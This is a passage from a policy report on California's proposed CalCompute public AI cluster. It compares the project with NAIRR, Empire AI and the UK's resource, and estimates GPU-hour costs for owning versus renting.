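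The investigators thus depended on the company they were investigating for the means to do their work. This is a good argument for giving outsiders their own computing power, though CalCompute would not have removed the dependence. The credits paid for access to a model that ran on OpenAI's machines, and a public cluster cannot run a model that its developer keeps private. The investigators could have read the records with an open-weight model on public chips, perhaps with worse results, but they would still have needed OpenAI to hand them over.

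CalCompute would therefore help most with open-weight models, which researchers can download, run and alter on their own machines. Outsiders can usually study a private model only by sending requests to the company's servers and examining the answers. The company does the computing, sets the price and can close a researcher's account. To get independent tests of these models, a state would have to require companies to give researchers access, and perhaps to let them see internal records.

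GovOps' wider package addresses part of this problem, since its mandatory assessments would cover a model's training, development and release. Verification organizations would presumably get the access this requires. University researchers with time on CalCompute would not automatically get the same access, and SB 53 does not provide it. Without a rule granting them access, the state could pay for a testing center that cannot test the most powerful models.

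Romo supports the recommendations and the emphasis on independent testing, but he does not want testing to define CalCompute. He told StateScoop that testing is very important but "such a small aspect of what we're talking about." He sees a larger need for communities to have some control over a technology that private companies now direct. His group wants the cluster to serve universities, nonprofits and community organizations that cannot afford commercial AI services.

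These aims can share a cluster, but they would compete for time on it. Safety testing is in a stronger political position because it now has an official recommendation and a proposed source of money, while broader access has neither. If AI developers pay for CalCompute through a surcharge, they will have grounds to object to every use unrelated to safety.

### The colleges' own plans and the next budget

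California's public colleges are making their own AI plans without waiting for CalCompute. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), a story by the news site CalMatters, reports that UC announced another deal with OpenAI in November to give students ChatGPT. UC is also considering its own data centers and in-house alternatives to commercial chatbots, but has not made a formal proposal. College administrators told CalMatters that they did not want to depend on one supplier. Some technology leaders at the colleges also expect in-house systems to save money and keep data more secure.

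The California Community Colleges have gone further, asking the state for $21 million in the next budget to develop a more independent AI network. They say in their proposal that the network would cost a "fraction" of what commercial services do. California State University has held early talks with both other systems about working together.

A college chatbot runs a finished model for many students, each using a little computing power at a time. CalCompute, as a research cluster, would also have to let a single team use many chips at once, for days or weeks, to train or test a model. The same equipment can do some of both, and a UC data center built for chatbots would give the university buildings, power and staff that a CalCompute host would need. But it could also meet UC's most urgent demand for computing and leave the university less interested in hosting a cluster for outsiders.

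The colleges' request may also compete with CalCompute for money. The request is for $21 million, more than eight times the estimated cost of the official consortium, but it comes from an existing institution with students to serve and a definite plan. No agency is asking for a specific sum for CalCompute. Meanwhile, the state has been buying commercial AI for its own offices. StateScoop reports that in June Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price.

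The next decision will fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on January 4, 2027. Becerra has reportedly promised to pursue the GovOps recommendations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarized them as sweeping safety proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Becerra could act on these and still leave CalCompute unfunded. SB 53 called for the CalCompute report by January 1, and Becerra has to send the Legislature his first budget by January 10.

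## What a public cluster costs: CalCompute beside NAIRR, Empire AI and other programs

GovOps' $2.5 million estimate covers only the planning of CalCompute, and there is no official estimate for building the cluster. The best guides to that cost are NAIRR and Empire AI, which already give researchers computing power. NAIRR is a federal program that mostly shares machines run by other institutions, while Empire AI, in New York, buys its own.

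### NAIRR: a $2.6 billion plan and a smaller pilot

In a 2020 law, Congress told the National Science Foundation to set up a task force to plan the federal program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the price at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart. Each round would last six years, so some of the equipment would always be fairly new. An independent operator would run the program for $55 million to $65 million a year.

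The task force wanted partner institutions to run the hardware rather than have this operator run it all. The partners would offer time on their machines through a single website. The plan also provided for both serving many users at once and training models that need a great deal of computing power. SB 53 leaves CalCompute's designers to choose between those two needs.

NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher at an eligible US organization submits a request of up to about three pages covering the project's goal, the computing time it needs and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each request, in roughly monthly rounds. A committee with a member from every organization that supplies resources then matches successful projects to machines, sometimes for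 less time than the team requested. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can keep their requests hidden from the companies that supply resources.

Teams hear back within three months and wait another one to three weeks for access. They have a year to use their computing time and must make their results public. For a first test, a team can get up to three months on one system after a review of two weeks or less. Teachers can request computing power for their classes.

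The guide lists 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 and related Grace Hopper chips on five federally supported systems. Some of these systems also serve other NSF programs, so not all of the chips are reserved for NAIRR.

Private donors add to this capacity. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes the cloud company's gift of one million hours on H100 chips, equal to about 114 chips running for a year. Donated capacity can also become unavailable. In January 2026, the guide listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause". But Anthropic and OpenAI give NAIRR researchers access that public machines can't, because their models run only on commercial servers.

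### NAIRR's operator and its unsettled legal basis

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). In September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years.

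The award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for an operator. It pays for coordination and management but not new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals.

Who runs CalCompute matters as much as how much California spends on it. The San Diego center is part of UC San Diego, so UC already has staff who know how to review requests and support users across many machines. That makes UC a more credible host, although those staff may be too busy to take on a second program.

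No statute establishes NAIRR yet. The CREATE AI Act would do so, and a House committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies, Roll Call (2026) reported. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. NSF's budget for the fiscal year that began in October was also unsettled, and on November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft.

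### Empire AI: New York buys its own machines

Empire AI is closer to the cluster that Wiener proposed. It is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and both of New York's public university systems. It has more than $500 million in public and private backing, according to Governor Hochul's office (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026).

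Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in early 2024, and its first machine, Alpha, was running at the University at Buffalo by October. The Simons Foundation, a private charity, made Alpha possible, so the consortium could start before it had built a permanent center. Columbia University lists Alpha's original hardware as 13 servers with eight H100 GPUs each, or 104 in total. RPI reports that it has since grown to 24 servers and 192 GPUs.

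The second machine, Beta, cost $40 million, which came from the state's economic development agency, according to The Central New York Business Journal. UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta* reports that it has 288 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Hochul announced in August 2026 that Beta was fully online. By then Alpha had supported more than 130 projects, and over 300 were waiting to use Beta. The waiting list is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much computing time those projects need.

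New York's Empire AI once expected to finish its permanent center in 2026, but Governor Hochul's office now expects completion by the end of 2027. Columbia expects the third machine, Gamma, to be fully running in the first half of 2028. California has to write a framework first, so it should expect to wait longer.

Empire AI also serves a narrower group than supporters want CalCompute to serve. Its members are research institutions, not startups or community groups, and UAlbany offers access to its faculty, staff, postdoctoral researchers and students. Columbia warns that the system is not certified for sensitive data such as patients' records, which rules out some medical research.

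| | NAIRR | Empire AI | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | Universities, laboratories and companies | The consortium | Undecided, but SB 53 calls for a "fully owned" platform |
| Who pays | Federal agencies and private donors | New York State, members and donors | Nobody yet |
| Who decides on access | Reviewers, then a committee of suppliers | The consortium and its members | Left to the framework report |
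| Who may use them | Mainly US researchers and educators | Researchers at member institutions | Left to the framework report |
| What is running | A national network of shared systems | Alpha and Beta | Nothing |

The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource is more centralized. The national government funds a few large machines, chiefly Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, and the universities run them. In a California version, the state would buy a cluster and UC would operate it. This would fit SB 53's ownership rule more easily than NAIRR's mix of shared and donated machines, but the state would have to pay for most of it up front.

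### What 1,000 GPUs would cost

New York paid $40 million for Beta, which has 288 GPUs. That is about $139,000 per GPU, including its share of the servers, network and storage. At the same rate, 1,000 GPUs would cost about $139 million. This estimate is probably high, because Beta also includes machines without GPUs and a larger order might earn a discount. The estimate excludes the cost of a new building.

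The cost of each useful hour is then:

(purchase price ÷ years of service + yearly power + yearly staff) ÷ GPU-hours used per year

Power and staff costs have to be assumed. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power would cost about $3.5 million a year. Twenty employees at $250,000 each, including benefits, would cost $5 million a year. The staff cost falls between the $7 million a year that NSF pays NAIRR's operator and the $2.5 million a year that New York's state university system would contribute to running Empire AI under a 2025 proposal that Empire AI described.

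If the machines last four years, the total cost is about $43 million a year. A thousand GPUs provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year, but some go unused because of repairs, gaps between jobs or a lack of users.

| Years of service | Yearly cost | Cost per GPU-hour at 40% use | At 60% use | At 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $54.8 million | $15.64 | $10.43 | $7.82 |
| 4 | $43.2 million | $12.34 | $8.22 | $6.17 |
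| 6 | $31.7 million | $9.03 | $6.02 | $4.52 |

The same machines could therefore cost $4.52 or $15.64 per useful hour, depending on how long they last and how heavily they are used. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 50 cents an hour at 80% use. But if the state paid half as much per GPU, the hourly cost of machines that last four years and run at 80% use would fall from $6.17 to $3.69.

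A surcharge on safety assessments could hardly cover this. For an assumed 5% surcharge to raise $43 million a year, AI developers would have to spend about $865 million a year on assessments, or about $432 million at 10%. Even if every assessment cost $400,000, as much as the computing credits for the investigation of OpenAI's agents, the state would need more than 2,100 assessments a year at the 5% rate. If the Legislature or a donor bought the machines, a 5% surcharge could cover power and staff with $170 million in assessments, but that is also a lot for a market that barely exists.

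### Owning or renting

The table also gives the cloud price below which renting would be cheaper for the state than owning. At four years and 80% use, that price is $6.17 an hour for a comparable GPU.

If the commercial price were $5, a cluster that lasted four years would have to be busy 99% of the time to match it, which is practically impossible. A cluster that lasted six years would need to be busy only 72% of the time. If the price were $8, the four-year cluster would need to be busy 62% of the time. Real quotes depend on the chip, the length of the contract and how much capacity is free, so the state would need firm offers before it could choose.

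Renting has advantages that an hourly price doesn't reflect. The state could start within months, stop if few people used the service, and move to newer chips as they came out. If it gave researchers vouchers to spend at a cloud company of their choice, it wouldn't need to pick one supplier. It would still have to pay people to choose projects and help users, so some of the $5 million staff cost would remain.

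The main argument for owning a cluster is that research demand lasts all year. California's community colleges also expect to save money with their own AI network, but it would run already trained models for students, so a research cluster may not bring the same savings. Owning also gives researchers some security if lawmakers cut funding, because a cluster needs only power and staff to keep running, while a voucher program ends when the credits run out.

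SB 53's "fully owned and hosted" rule already favors buying over renting. If firm quotes showed that renting would cost less, the Legislature would probably have to change the law to allow it.

### Aging chips, small scale and the same suppliers

A state that buys all its GPUs at once will soon own an outdated cluster. Hochul's office says that Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models, and Alpha had been running for less than two years.

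The NAIRR Task Force proposed spreading out the purchases. For a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that would mean buying about 333 every two years, at roughly $46 million each time, and it would work only if lawmakers kept funding it. Older chips can also stay useful. In January 2026, NAIRR still offered 472 Nvidia V100s, a 2017 model that is good enough for teaching and small experiments.

A state cluster would also be tiny next to a leading company's. In 2024, Meta alone was aiming for 350,000 GPUs. Nvidia rates a B200 at a little over 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A thousand B200s would have about a fortieth of the minimum speed for a "computing cluster" in the first version of SB 1047. At full theoretical speed, they would need more than 15 months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for that bill's safety rules.

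CalCompute at this size could not compete with the leading companies in building models, which would cost many times more. Most academic research needs far less computing power. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' study used four GPUs, so 1,000 GPUs could serve 250 such projects at once. CalCompute could also give one team several hundred GPUs for a few weeks, which few universities can do.

Much of the public money would still go to a dominant supplier. Equipment accounts for 80% of the yearly cost in the four-year example. Empire AI's machines use Nvidia's GPUs, as do the five newest GPU systems in NAIRR's guide. If California bought a similar cluster, it would avoid paying Amazon, Google or Microsoft for cloud services but would probably pay Nvidia instead.

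Supporters can reply that ownership changes who controls the machines, even if the same companies make them. Romo, the director of the independent consortium, told StateScoop that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology." A public owner could decide who gets time and protect research that a supplier dislikes. It could also try other chips, though researchers would have to adapt some of their software. The San Diego center's Voyager system, for example, has 336 AI processors from Intel.

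### Linking machines that campuses already own

California could also begin with the GPUs it already has. CENIC, which runs the high-speed network connecting California's universities, schools and libraries, presents this approach in *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model* as an alternative to expensive supercomputing centers. Each campus keeps its machines and lets others use them when they are idle. UC San Diego already leads a project of this kind, the National Research Platform.

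Federal money is available for such partnerships. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program for state and regional AI hubs. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from Granted, a company that helps people find grants, reports that NSF planned about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years, with at most one per state or region. NSF would pay for coordination and training, and the members would provide the computers. Proposals were due on November 4.

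Even the largest award would come to only $2.4 million a year, a small fraction of the $43 million in the example. Sharing saves money only if campuses have idle machines. Departments are likely to put their own researchers first, and many will be busy at the same times, such as before conference deadlines. Distance is a harder limit, because links between campuses are too slow for scattered GPUs to work like a single cluster. Sharing therefore suits the many projects that need only a few chips, but not those that need hundreds.

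It is also unclear whether a network of campus machines would count as "fully owned and hosted" under SB 53. The state could still set up such a network without calling it CalCompute. Romo's survey would help find the idle machines, and a year of records from a shared network would show how many GPU-hours researchers use and how often they ask for more chips than any single campus can offer. Planners could then base the size of a new cluster on measured demand.
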